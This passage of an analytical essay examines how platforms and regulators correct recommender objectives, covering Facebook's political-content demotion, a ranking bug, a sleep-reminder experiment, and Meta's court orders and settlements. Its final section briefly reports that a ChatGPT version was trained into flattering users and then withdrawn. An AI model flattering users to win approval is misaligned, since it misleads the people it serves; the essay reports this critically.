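Facebook's demotion of political content lasted much longer than either the election measures or the Explore test. After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook said it wanted to show people less politics, and in February 2021 it began testing ways to do so. It extended the tests that August, applied the change worldwide in July 2022 and tightened it in April 2023. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it was ending the policy, saying the approach had been too blunt and that it would bring political posts back in a more personalised way.

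Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the effect from outside Meta. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to mid-February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. They used reactions as a stand-in for visibility because only Meta knows how many people saw each post. For comparison, they added 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

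| Period | Estimated reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| Before April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by 78% from the 2020–21 peak to the lowest period, although the organisations were posting about as often as before. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78% over the same years, so it is unlikely that people had simply stopped reacting to posts on Facebook. The sharpest drops also came close to the dates when Meta extended or tightened the policy.

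The 78% includes some decline that would probably have happened anyway, because the starting point covers a presidential election and the first year of the pandemic, when people paid unusual attention to news. Measured from the period before April 2020, the fall is 66%. The non-news pages are also an imperfect comparison. When Facebook removes a news story from a feed, something else takes its place, so the policy may have caused part of the non-news pages' gain. If it did, comparing the two groups exaggerates how much news lost.

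By early 2025 reactions had almost doubled from their 2024 level but were still only half their peak. The researchers' statistical method placed the start of the recovery between mid-November and mid-January, so it may have begun before Meta's announcement, perhaps because of Trump's victory and return to office. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data end five weeks after the reversal, so they don't show whether that pattern lasted.

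### What Meta knew about the side effects

Meta's own research had found problems with the policy long before 2025, according to documents described in a January 2023 Wall Street Journal story, which Election Law Blog excerpts. The company had gone further than almost anyone outside knew, but had backed away from its most drastic option, stopping recommendations of political content altogether.

Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that an internal analysis concluded that demoting political content could make Facebook seem less political, but at a "high and inefficient cost". Engagement with established outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, while less trustworthy outlets gained. Users were less satisfied and gave less money through Facebook's fundraising tool. Social Media Today reports that overall engagement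 did not rise as the company had hoped, and that Facebook gradually restored some political content.

The gain for less trustworthy outlets seems to conflict with Talaga and colleagues' finding that low-quality sources lost the most. Both could be right, because the internal analysis covered tests of particular versions of the demotion, while the outside study covered four years and several versions. The two also probably sorted outlets differently, and a ranking change can help one kind of weak publisher while hurting another.

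Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out* quotes an internal presentation that cast doubt on the policy's basic approach. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but were bothered by divisiveness and misinformation. The policy did not improve Facebook's reputation either, since about 60% of American users thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics both before and after the change.

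Facebook had demoted posts by topic, but its users were complaining about quality. A report on a city budget and a false rumour about a candidate are both political, so the policy demoted both. There was therefore a good case for replacing it by 2023 at the latest. A better replacement would have demoted only divisive and false political posts. Instead, Meta restored political content, and in the same announcement said it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on speech.

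The timing suggests that politics mattered more than the research. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Zuckerberg had expected the earlier policies to win goodwill, especially from Democrats, but met hostility from both parties. Republicans said the rules punished the right, Democrats blamed him for polarisation, and 42 state attorneys general were suing over harm to children. In 2024 the threats were aimed at Zuckerberg personally. Meta was right that the policy was blunt, but its staff had been saying so for at least two years, and it acted only weeks before a new president took office.

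### A demotion that ran backwards

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was supposed to demote posts by accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught sharing false news, but it was giving those posts extra distribution, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge obtained the internal report, which described the episode as a "massive ranking failure" (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022).

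The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During those months the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. The report estimated that as many as half of all feed views had been exposed to possible "integrity risks". This figure is the share of views that the faulty system handled, not the share of posts that were harmful.

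Meta confirmed the fault. A spokesman said the company had detected inconsistencies five times, that these coincided with small, temporary rises in its internal measures, and that there had been no meaningful long-term effect. Meta's account and the reported 30% rise in views of posts by repeat offenders may both be accurate. Those posts are a small part of what people see, so a 30% rise in their views would barely change an average across the whole feed.

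According to internal documents, the fault dated to 2019, more than two years before anyone noticed its effects. Carpenter (2022) cited the episode as evidence in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that faults in such a complex system were inevitable and understandable, and asked how anybody outside the company would learn of them. The public learned of this one through a leaked report.

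Another correction failed because of how Facebook defined a political group. Before the 2020 election, the company promised to stop recommending political groups to Americans, and its records list this measure as one of the few it never withdrew. But The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) found that the system classified groups using only their last seven days of content. A group that went a week without posts the software recognised as political dropped off the blocked list, and Facebook could recommend it again.

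About 12% of the list turned over in this way. This turnover accounted for nearly 90% of the political-group recommendations that Facebook counted in its investigation, so the definition caused far more of them than the classifier's other mistakes did. Keeping a group on the list for several months after its last political post would be a simple fix. The ban on recommending political groups was among Facebook's longest-lasting election measures, but these recommendations got through while it was in force, so the case is also a warning against judging a correction by whether it is switched on.

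### A reminder to sleep that kept people awake

A recommender can undo a correction even when the software works as intended. It constantly retrains on what people watch, including what they watch because of the correction.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video services, which has more than 400 million daily users. The service wanted people to spend less time on it late at night. It had 28 celebrities record videos, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022.

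The service randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the reminders' scores for these users:

score = usual score + bonus

Everything else about the ranking stayed the same. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear without guaranteeing it, and stopped once a user had received one. So the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that an average user receives in a day.

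The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the service at night and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the majority who never saw a reminder. If the whole difference came from the extra 16% who saw one, their use at night rose by about 93%.

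The effect outlasted the bonus campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

### How the recommender learned from the campaign

The researchers' explanation starts with missing information about users' tastes. Suppose the system has wrongly estimated that a user has little interest in celebrities. It rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence to correct the estimate. The sleep reminder, which features one of her favourite actors, is shown anyway because of its bonus. The service meant the video as advice, but when she watches it to the end, the recommender raises its estimate of her interest in celebrities and offers her more entertainment the next evening.

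The changes in people's feeds fit this account. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations that were for games was 3.9% larger in the campaign group than in the comparison group, and the share for anime was 2.5% larger. Both are popular with people who watch celebrity videos. The share for books fell by 2.4%, and the share for cars fell by 1.8%. In general, the more closely a topic was associated with celebrity entertainment before the campaign, the more its share grew. The campaign had no measurable effect on live streams, which the bonus did not cover, or on people who never opened the app at night.

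The videos may instead have worked as advertisements that made people like the service more. The researchers argue against this because people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, not especially those related to celebrities. They acknowledge, however, that they cannot rule it out. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to be statistically reliable.

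An increase of 93% after a single short video is surprisingly large, and other services would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the figure. The direction of the effect is better established than its size in any one person, because assignment was random and the groups had behaved alike beforehand. The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being.

The campaign did not change the objective. The service's scores still rewarded viewing time, likes and shares, so the service used any new knowledge of a user's tastes to keep that user watching. If the score had also penalised late-night viewing, the same knowledge might have done less harm. An operator that wants to keep its objective could at least exclude reactions to a safety message from the recommender's training data.

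### An owner for each correction

Corrections need someone whose job is to keep them working. On 2 December 2020, while Facebook was withdrawing its break-glass measures, Rosen announced that the company would split the civic integrity team, which had designed them, among its other parts. Facebook said this would spread the team's lessons more widely, but it also meant that the people who best understood the measures were changing jobs while others decided which to keep.

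Without a strong owner, a correction can lapse by mistake and not be restored. In internal records, an employee noted on 8 December that Facebook had mistakenly switched off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful and violent speech. The company left them off because it judged that the mistake was unlikely to be obvious and that reactivating them was not worth the risk.

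An owner needs the power to restore a correction after an accident like that. Other teams should have to tell the owner before they change anything the correction depends on, such as the definition of a political group or the label for a comment. Otherwise the owner will learn about a conflict only after the harm has returned.

### A standing metric

The owner also needs a daily measure of whether the correction is working. The obvious measure, views of harmful posts, also rises and falls with the news. In the 2022 case, the engineers saw these views rise but still needed five months to find and fix the cause.

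A more direct test is to divide each demoted post's score after the demotion by its score before. If a rule should halve scores, the ratio should be 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the rule has stopped working, and a ratio above 1 means it is boosting the posts. This test does not depend on how much misinformation is circulating, so it might have exposed the fault in 2019. It would not have exposed the problem with political groups, because the system applied the ban correctly to every group on a faulty list. Staff would have had to read a random sample of recommended groups to find that problem.

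### A long-run holdout

A correction that works as designed may still stop being useful if people adapt to it or another change makes it redundant. A long-run holdout can show whether this has happened. The sleep campaign's effect on night use was still measurable after eight weeks, which is a good argument for patience.

For emergency measures, a more useful test is to withdraw the measure from 1% of users before withdrawing it from everyone. If those users see 40% more incitement than the rest, the danger has not passed, even if overall incitement is low. If they see no more than the rest, the operator has a good reason to end the measure. Facebook lowered the strength of several measures in steps during December, which could have served a similar purpose. However, when the strength changes for everyone at once, the operator cannot separate the effect of the measure from the effect of events.

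A holdout from a safety feature needs the limits on size and duration that TikTok's lacked. The users with the feature and those without it can also influence each other, both through reshares and because the recommender is trained on everybody's behaviour, so what one group does affects what the other is shown. Luo and colleagues think their estimates may be too low for this reason.

### A rule on who may reverse it

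When a company launches a correction, it should decide who can end it and what evidence they need. The rule should allow reversals, because ending the Explore feed was the right decision. But removing a correction should require the same kind of evidence as launching one. If a team had to estimate a demotion's effect on sessions before launching it, anyone who wants to remove it should have to estimate the effect on harm.

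An expiry date can be part of such a rule. Facebook's emergency measures ended by default, so employees who liked the calmer feed had to argue for keeping it. The company could instead have set a review date for each measure and kept it running until someone had weighed its benefits against its drawbacks. Ending by default is safer for a measure that deletes posts on weak evidence, but a measure that only changes the weight of a publisher's quality score is better left running until the review.

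Someone outside the growth and policy teams should have to approve a reversal, and the company should record the reason, the expected effect and the date. Brown and Levin's public note on transparent authorship did some of this, giving a date and a reason but no figures. Such a rule would have caught the accidental withdrawals of December 2020 and required the company to decide whether to keep them. It would not have stopped the reversal of January 2025, because Zuckerberg controls Meta and can change its internal rules. At most, it could have required him to record what Meta's researchers expected to happen when political content returned.

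## Corrections imposed by courts and regulators

Zuckerberg cannot rewrite a court order as he can Meta's internal rules. In 2026, judges, state attorneys general and the European Commission tried to correct Meta's or TikTok's feeds. Most of their measures limit when or for how long teenagers can use a feed. Few address the recommender's objective, which determines what teenagers see while using the feed.

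Suppose a teenager watches for 180 minutes a day and spends 10% of that time, or 18 minutes, on distressing videos. A two-hour limit would reduce the 18 minutes to 12. A better objective that halves the share of distressing videos would reduce it to 9 without any limit, and both together would reduce it to 6.

### The New Mexico verdict and order

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it made false statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated the sexual exploitation of children (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told the jury to count the under-18s who used the platforms because they lacked proper information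 about the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The verdict therefore concerned Meta's statements to the public rather than its ranking of posts.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to clean air. He ruled on 6 August 2026 that it had, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other companies share the blame.

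The fund pays for the consequences of the harm and leaves the feed as it is. Biedscheid also ordered three changes to the apps for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- Meta must stop most push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and during school hours.
- It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It must limit each user to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.

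The state had asked for the 90-hour limit, along with a ban on autoplay that it did not get, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). Ninety hours is three hours a day over a 30-day month, so a teenager who averages two hours a day would not reach the limit. But the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours in 30 days, and would have to cut back by at least 38%. However, a monthly limit still allows six hours a day for the first half of the month.

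### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Judge Biedscheid accepted much of the state's case against engagement ranking, finding that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, testified as an expert that Meta ranks posts to maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan also said that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, rely less on impulsive behaviour, and measure value over longer periods than its usual short experiments.

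Even so, paragraph 173 of the ruling grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta’s algorithms". Biedscheid gave three reasons.

First, Biedscheid considered the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. He adopted the comparison and wrote that changing the algorithm as the state wished would be like putting the factory into receivership.

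This is a reasonable objection to an order such as "give more weight to well-being", because the judge would have to decide every year whether Meta had given it enough. But a court could be more exact and tell Meta to remove predicted viewing time from the ranking of teenagers' feeds, or to test a formula based on survey answers and publish the results. The order would also have to cover training labels and launch metrics, because Meta could otherwise use them to restore the old feed.

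The second reason was that Biedscheid thought an order to change the algorithm would probably violate both Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and such an order would directly alter how Meta displays those posts. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because that claim concerned the company's own designs.

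Biedscheid relied in part on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not cover them. That reasoning can make a feed easier to sue over than to correct, because the First Amendment may protect a company's own expression from a judge who wants to change it. But on 5 August, the day before Biedscheid ruled, a federal judge in a Californian case found that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry. That decision does not bind a state court in New Mexico or settle the question about Section 230.

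The third reason was competition. Meta was the only company in court, although a 2024 survey had found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid thought that restricting autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations on Meta's apps alone could damage the company unreasonably, and that such rules should come from legislators or the executive. Meta had also complained that the state had singled it out. In a filing quoted in Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*, its lawyers argued that building separate apps for one state made no economic or engineering sense.

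IAPP's *A view from DC*, a legal commentary from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the judge held Meta responsible even though the mental health crisis has many other causes. He also did not accept other platforms' contribution as an excuse, but he let their absence from the case limit what Meta has to change. On this reasoning, the more companies use a harmful design, the harder it is for a court to correct it at any one of them. But he was right to worry that teenagers would switch platforms, since moving from Instagram to TikTok would not obviously help them.

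The evidence of harm was also too broad to identify a better formula. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have it without social media. He used a 2023 survey and adjusted for other influences it recorded. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid preferred the state's reading of the evidence as a whole. Ward's estimate covers all social media, including messages, bullying and lost sleep, so it can help a court decide that Meta should pay but not which weight in the formula to change.

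### The recommendations that the judge did forbid

Biedscheid did order one direct change to what Meta's systems may recommend, which is that they must never suggest an under-18 user's account to an adult who isn't already connected to that user. In a 2020 internal chat, a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. According to a 2019 internal document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers.

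The rule against recommending minors' accounts to adults is a filter, so it leaves the system's objective unchanged. It is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can set up an adult test account and check whether it is shown any minors. A single one is a violation. A court can more easily forbid one kind of recommendation than decide what a ranking formula should value.

The judge refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not made clear what the monitor would measure. Meta has to report on its own compliance twice a year, starting on 31 December 2026. The judge also ordered Meta to keep its research data library open and gave university review boards, rather than Meta, the power to decide which researchers qualify. This partly answers Wagner's complaint that outside researchers in the 2020 election studies depended on the company's permission. The order still doesn't let researchers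 change the ranking and compare the results.

### What is in force in New Mexico

Meta says it will appeal, according to News From The States. Torrez expects an appeal to take months or years and intends to press for payment in the meantime. The five-year period for the changes began on 6 August 2026 but pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so an appeal may delay the changes without shortening the period.

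Two other cases, easily confused with this one, do not set a new objective for a feed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit over social media addiction and awarded $6 million. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In October New Mexico won a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about user data, but experts think an appeal court may well reduce it (Knauth and Jones, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026).

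### The agreement with 51 attorneys general

The states' joint case against Meta went to trial in federal court in California on 18 August 2026. The two sides settled eight days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denies the allegations and any liability.

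New Mexico is not a party, so its teenagers have different rules:

| | New Mexico order | Agreement with 51 attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
| Total over 30 days | 90 hours | 60 hours, plus messaging and long videos |
| At night | Most notifications off, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Most notifications off for the same hours, and feeds blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. |
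| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Chronological feed | Not ordered | Optional |
| Who checks | Meta reports on itself | Independent auditor |

The agreement took effect on 27 August, but most of the changes come later. Meta's first payment was due by 26 September, and the two sides had until 26 October to choose an auditor. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the chronological option and to interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. The two-hour limit and the night block are due by late February 2027, and most of the new age checks by August 2027. As of 5 December 2026, none of the main deadlines for changing the apps had passed, but two duties already applied. Meta may not make misleading claims about its safety features, and it must maintain the content protections it says Instagram already has.

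These protections include interruptions to long runs of posts about dieting, fitness, muscular bodies or living with mental distress. They serve the same purpose as TikTok's dispersion tool. Many companies have a rule like this, but Meta can no longer drop its own in the participating states without answering to a court. That solves part of the problem with Facebook's earlier election measures, which nobody outside the company could make it keep.

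### How strict the time limit is

Meta's two-hour limit is stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could dismiss with a passcode. Once a teenager reaches Meta's limit, the feeds stop until midnight, and only a parent who supervises the account can allow more time. The parent chooses whether the change lasts for the day, a week, 30 days or until further notice. Parents may well choose the last option, so the limit's effect will depend on what they decide.

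Teenagers may also try to get around the limit with a second account or a false age. Meta has to add up the time across accounts that it can link to the same person, using clues such as phone numbers and device identifiers. It also has to meet targets for recognising minors. If it buys a commercial age-checking method, that method must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Teenagers mistaken for adults could escape every restriction even if Meta met its targets.

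A time limit that stops people from watching can also reduce the viewing time Meta would lose by adopting a better objective. Suppose a teenager would watch for three hours a day with the present ranking and two and a half hours with a gentler one. Without a limit, Meta would lose half an hour of viewing by switching to the gentler ranking. With a two-hour limit, it would lose nothing, because the teenager would reach the limit either way. Meta would have less reason to reject the gentler ranking for such teenagers, although it would still lose time from those who normally stop before two hours. The agreement does not require Meta to take advantage of this.

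### The optional chronological feed

Only one part of the agreement lets teenagers opt out of the engagement objective. They will be able to choose a home feed that shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Meta has to offer this to each new teenage user within ten days of identifying them, and again every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. It may not preselect an answer or make one more prominent. Parents who supervise an account can choose the feed for their child.

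The neutral wording matters because people use Instagram less with a chronological feed, which gives Meta a commercial reason to discourage them from choosing it. A repeated question should also reach more people than a setting hidden in a menu. But anyone who declines or ignores the offer stays on the engagement-ranked feed.

A chronological feed rewards accounts that post constantly, and in the 2020 election experiment it also showed users more untrustworthy posts. The agreement gives teenagers a choice between a feed ranked for engagement and one that is hardly ranked. It does not offer a feed ranked by what teenagers say they value, one of the alternatives Narayanan described in New Mexico.

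### Long videos and the two-hour clock

Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. Exempting long videos seems reasonable because 22 minutes is about the length of a television comedy without advertisements, and someone who chooses a programme and watches it to the end is probably not scrolling compulsively. Meta is not allowed to exempt compilations of short clips, or videos padded with silence or a still picture.

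But the exemption gives Meta a reason to move teenagers to long videos, and PPC Land regards this incentive as explicit. Someone who watches two hours of short clips and then three 25-minute videos has spent three and a quarter hours on the app, but only two count towards the limit. Meta may not suggest long videos once a teenager has reached the limit, but this rule does not stop it from recommending more of them earlier in the day. If the ranking system still maximises total viewing, it will tend to favour videos that don't count towards the limit.

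Parents will be able to see how much time their children spend on long videos. If that time grows as fast as the time on short videos falls, the limit will mainly have moved children from short videos to long ones.

### What the auditor can check

An independent auditor, paid by Meta, will review whether the company has made the promised changes. The auditor can ask for access to staff, records, internal messages and raw data. Each year the auditor will report any serious gaps, and Meta must correct them under a plan the auditor approves. The auditor will also publish an annual summary, the first of which is more than a year away.

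The auditor will have much more access than researchers or journalists have had, which may reveal problems that Meta's ordinary measures miss. For instance, the auditor will see how the interruptions affect teenagers who average more than 60 minutes a day and, separately, those who average more than 90.

The auditor checks whether Meta carries out the agreement, not whether the company's objective is a good one. The numerical targets that PPC Land describes concern age estimates, the removal of under-13s and the speed of replies to complaints. None covers how well teenagers sleep, how much distressing content they see or how much of their time they regret, so Meta could meet every target without reducing the harm.

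### How much Meta will pay

The official announcements give different totals, from about $17 billion to about $18 billion. The payment schedules explain most of the difference:

| Payment | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11,657 |
| The states' legal costs | $75 |
| Settlement of separate privacy complaints | $459 |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12,191** |
| Ten instalments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5,024 |
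| **Maximum** | **$17,215** |

California rounds the maximum to "up to $17 billion." New Jersey gives a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, which is also close to the schedules. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion and describes $12.7 billion of that as guaranteed. It counts 52 attorneys general, including Texas's, although Texas was not among the states in the signed agreement. Meta expects to make a payment to Texas, which may explain why its figure is higher.

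Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The charge is smaller than the guaranteed total, probably because Meta will pay over ten years. Operating profit fell 37%, but would have risen without the charge. Revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion, or about $258 billion a year at the same pace. Each guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion is less than half of one per cent of that annual revenue.

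The size of the payment may deter other companies, but it does little to change Meta's daily decisions, because the guaranteed sum stays the same whether the feed gets better or worse. A team that proposes a correction next year will still have to explain any drop in sessions, and it will not be able to argue that the correction reduces what Meta owes the states. It could make that argument if the payment rose with the number of teenagers shown harmful runs of videos.

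### The clause about Snap, TikTok and YouTube

The agreement becomes stricter if Meta's main rivals accept similar duties. The limit would then fall to one hour a day on each app, with a maximum of two hours across Meta's apps, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. These rules could last the agreement's full ten years, compared with five for the first set.

The condition requires three rivals, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, to accept equivalent limits through a settlement, a law, or a voluntary change that an independent auditor certifies. Each would also need equally strict age checks and at least five years of audits. The condition extends to any new service that competes for the same time and has at least five million teenage users in the United States who average half an hour a day. TikTok has settled with Alabama, but an agreement between one company and one state cannot meet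 the condition.

The states receive the $5.02 billion only if matching limits are in place and rivals with annual profits above $10 billion owe the states comparable sums. If a state never meets these conditions, Meta keeps that state's share.

The clause gives the attorneys general a strong financial reason to pursue the other companies. It also discourages leniency, because a state that later gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms than Meta's has to ease Meta's terms as well. If Meta accepts a stricter time limit elsewhere within two years, the 51 jurisdictions get the same limit.

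Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us." The company is campaigning for that change even though it would cost Meta another $5 billion and halve the time limit on each app. The public record fits two explanations. The first is that Meta expects equal limits to keep revenue from moving to rivals. The extra payment would be about $502 million a year, or 0.2% of Meta's revenue at its current pace, and Meta would recover it if equal limits protected slightly more than that share, though it might still lose advertising because of the stricter limit. The second is that Meta expects its rivals to refuse, in which case the campaign costs nothing and makes them look worse.

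The clause is good evidence that Meta and the states regard competition as an obstacle to time limits. When a teenager reaches the limit on Instagram and opens TikTok, Meta loses advertising revenue and the teenager's total viewing may not change. Even if every rival adopted the same one-hour limit, a teenager could still spend five hours a day across Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The clause also leaves out services that mainly offer messaging, games or AI chatbots, where teenagers might spend the time they save.

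It is weaker evidence that competition prevents companies from correcting their objectives, because the shared duties concern time limits and age checks and would not require any rival to change what its feed maximises. Facebook also rejected or weakened corrections because of publishers, politics and its own growth targets, which would all remain even if TikTok had the same time limit. Competition makes costly corrections harder, but a company can still make inexpensive ones alone.

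Meta's earlier claim that New Mexico's demands were impractical, and its threat to leave the state, also look less convincing. A few months later, it accepted time limits and night blocks in most of the country. The two sets of demands differed, and the cost of building new features is easier to justify for 51 jurisdictions than for one. Still, the agreement shows that Meta can run its apps under a stricter daily limit than New Mexico's.

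### The European Union asks for different signals

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, has come closer than any American court to challenging a recommender's objective. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the finding false and without merit.

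On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook and named the same four features. The agreement with the attorneys general covers three of these for American teenagers, at least as options, but not endless scrolling.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November) describes how the feed offers more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this repetition a danger to vulnerable adults as well as minors. It asked TikTok to rely on people's stated preferences instead of watch time.

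Learning from stated preferences instead of viewing time would change the objective itself. Suppose someone tells the app that they want football and cooking, but lingers on videos about loneliness late at night. A system that learns from viewing time will show them more videos about loneliness, while one that learns from stated preferences will show them more football, even if they watch it for less time.

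Stated preferences share the weaknesses of surveys. A depressed person may also sincerely ask for sad videos, so TikTok would still need a limit on repetition. The Commission would have to examine the weights, the training labels and the metrics that TikTok uses to approve changes to check that stated preferences had more than a token influence. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a platform's algorithms.

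### Whether European law can require a new objective

The legal basis for such a demand is open to criticism. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks, but it neither specifies what they should maximise nor bans ranking by viewing time. TikTok can argue that it has chosen other measures, such as dispersion, and that the law leaves this choice to the company. The Commission would then have to show that those measures are inadequate. Its November finding covers both how TikTok assessed the risks and how it responded to them.

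The flexible wording also helps the law stay effective. A law that banned one signal, such as viewing time, would soon be out of date, because an operator could switch to another that predicts the same behaviour. If a law instead requires the operator to reduce a harm, the operator has to keep correcting the system until the harm falls. But someone has to measure the harm well enough to prove a violation, and the operator owns most of the necessary data.

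After a preliminary finding, a company can examine the evidence, reply, and offer commitments before the Commission decides, and it does not yet have to change anything. If the Commission confirms a violation, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Meta's current rate of turnover, the maximum fine would be about $15.5 billion, more than the guaranteed part of its American settlement. A company facing such a fine would have a stronger reason to accept a loss of viewing time than Facebook had in its internal launch meetings.

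### A feed without profiling, by choice or by default

European law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests or behaviour. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because its apps made this option hard to find and went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them.

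In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a simple, direct way to leave the engagement-ranked feed, and to respect their choice afterwards. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. Like the American agreement, the ruling helps only people who choose to leave that feed.

In 2024 California and New York passed laws that bar services from giving minors a feed ranked on their personal data unless a parent consents. PPC Land reports that Google and Meta challenged California's restrictions in court in November 2025. Such laws will be much easier to defend if minors' feeds are not protected speech, as the federal judge held in August 2026.

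These laws avoid two of the problems that stopped Biedscheid. They apply to competing services as well as to Meta, and it is easier for an investigator to check whether a feed uses a minor's data than whether it promotes well-being. But they remove personalised ranking instead of improving it, and they do nothing for adults. They also differ from state to state. In PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Neama Rahmani, a former federal prosecutor, argues that Congress should set a single national rule. That would make it harder for a company to object that its rivals don't face the same restrictions, but a weak national rule could replace stronger state laws.

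## Chatbots tuned on user approval

The clause about rival services in Meta's settlement leaves out AI chatbots, although companies tune these on users' reactions too. A chatbot writes answers instead of sorting other people's posts, so it has no ranking formula to correct, but it does have an objective. In April 2025 OpenAI discovered that it had trained ChatGPT to flatter people, and it withdrew that version within days. OpenAI didn't retire the underlying model, GPT-4o, until February 2026, partly because paying users had demanded it back.

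### How approval enters training

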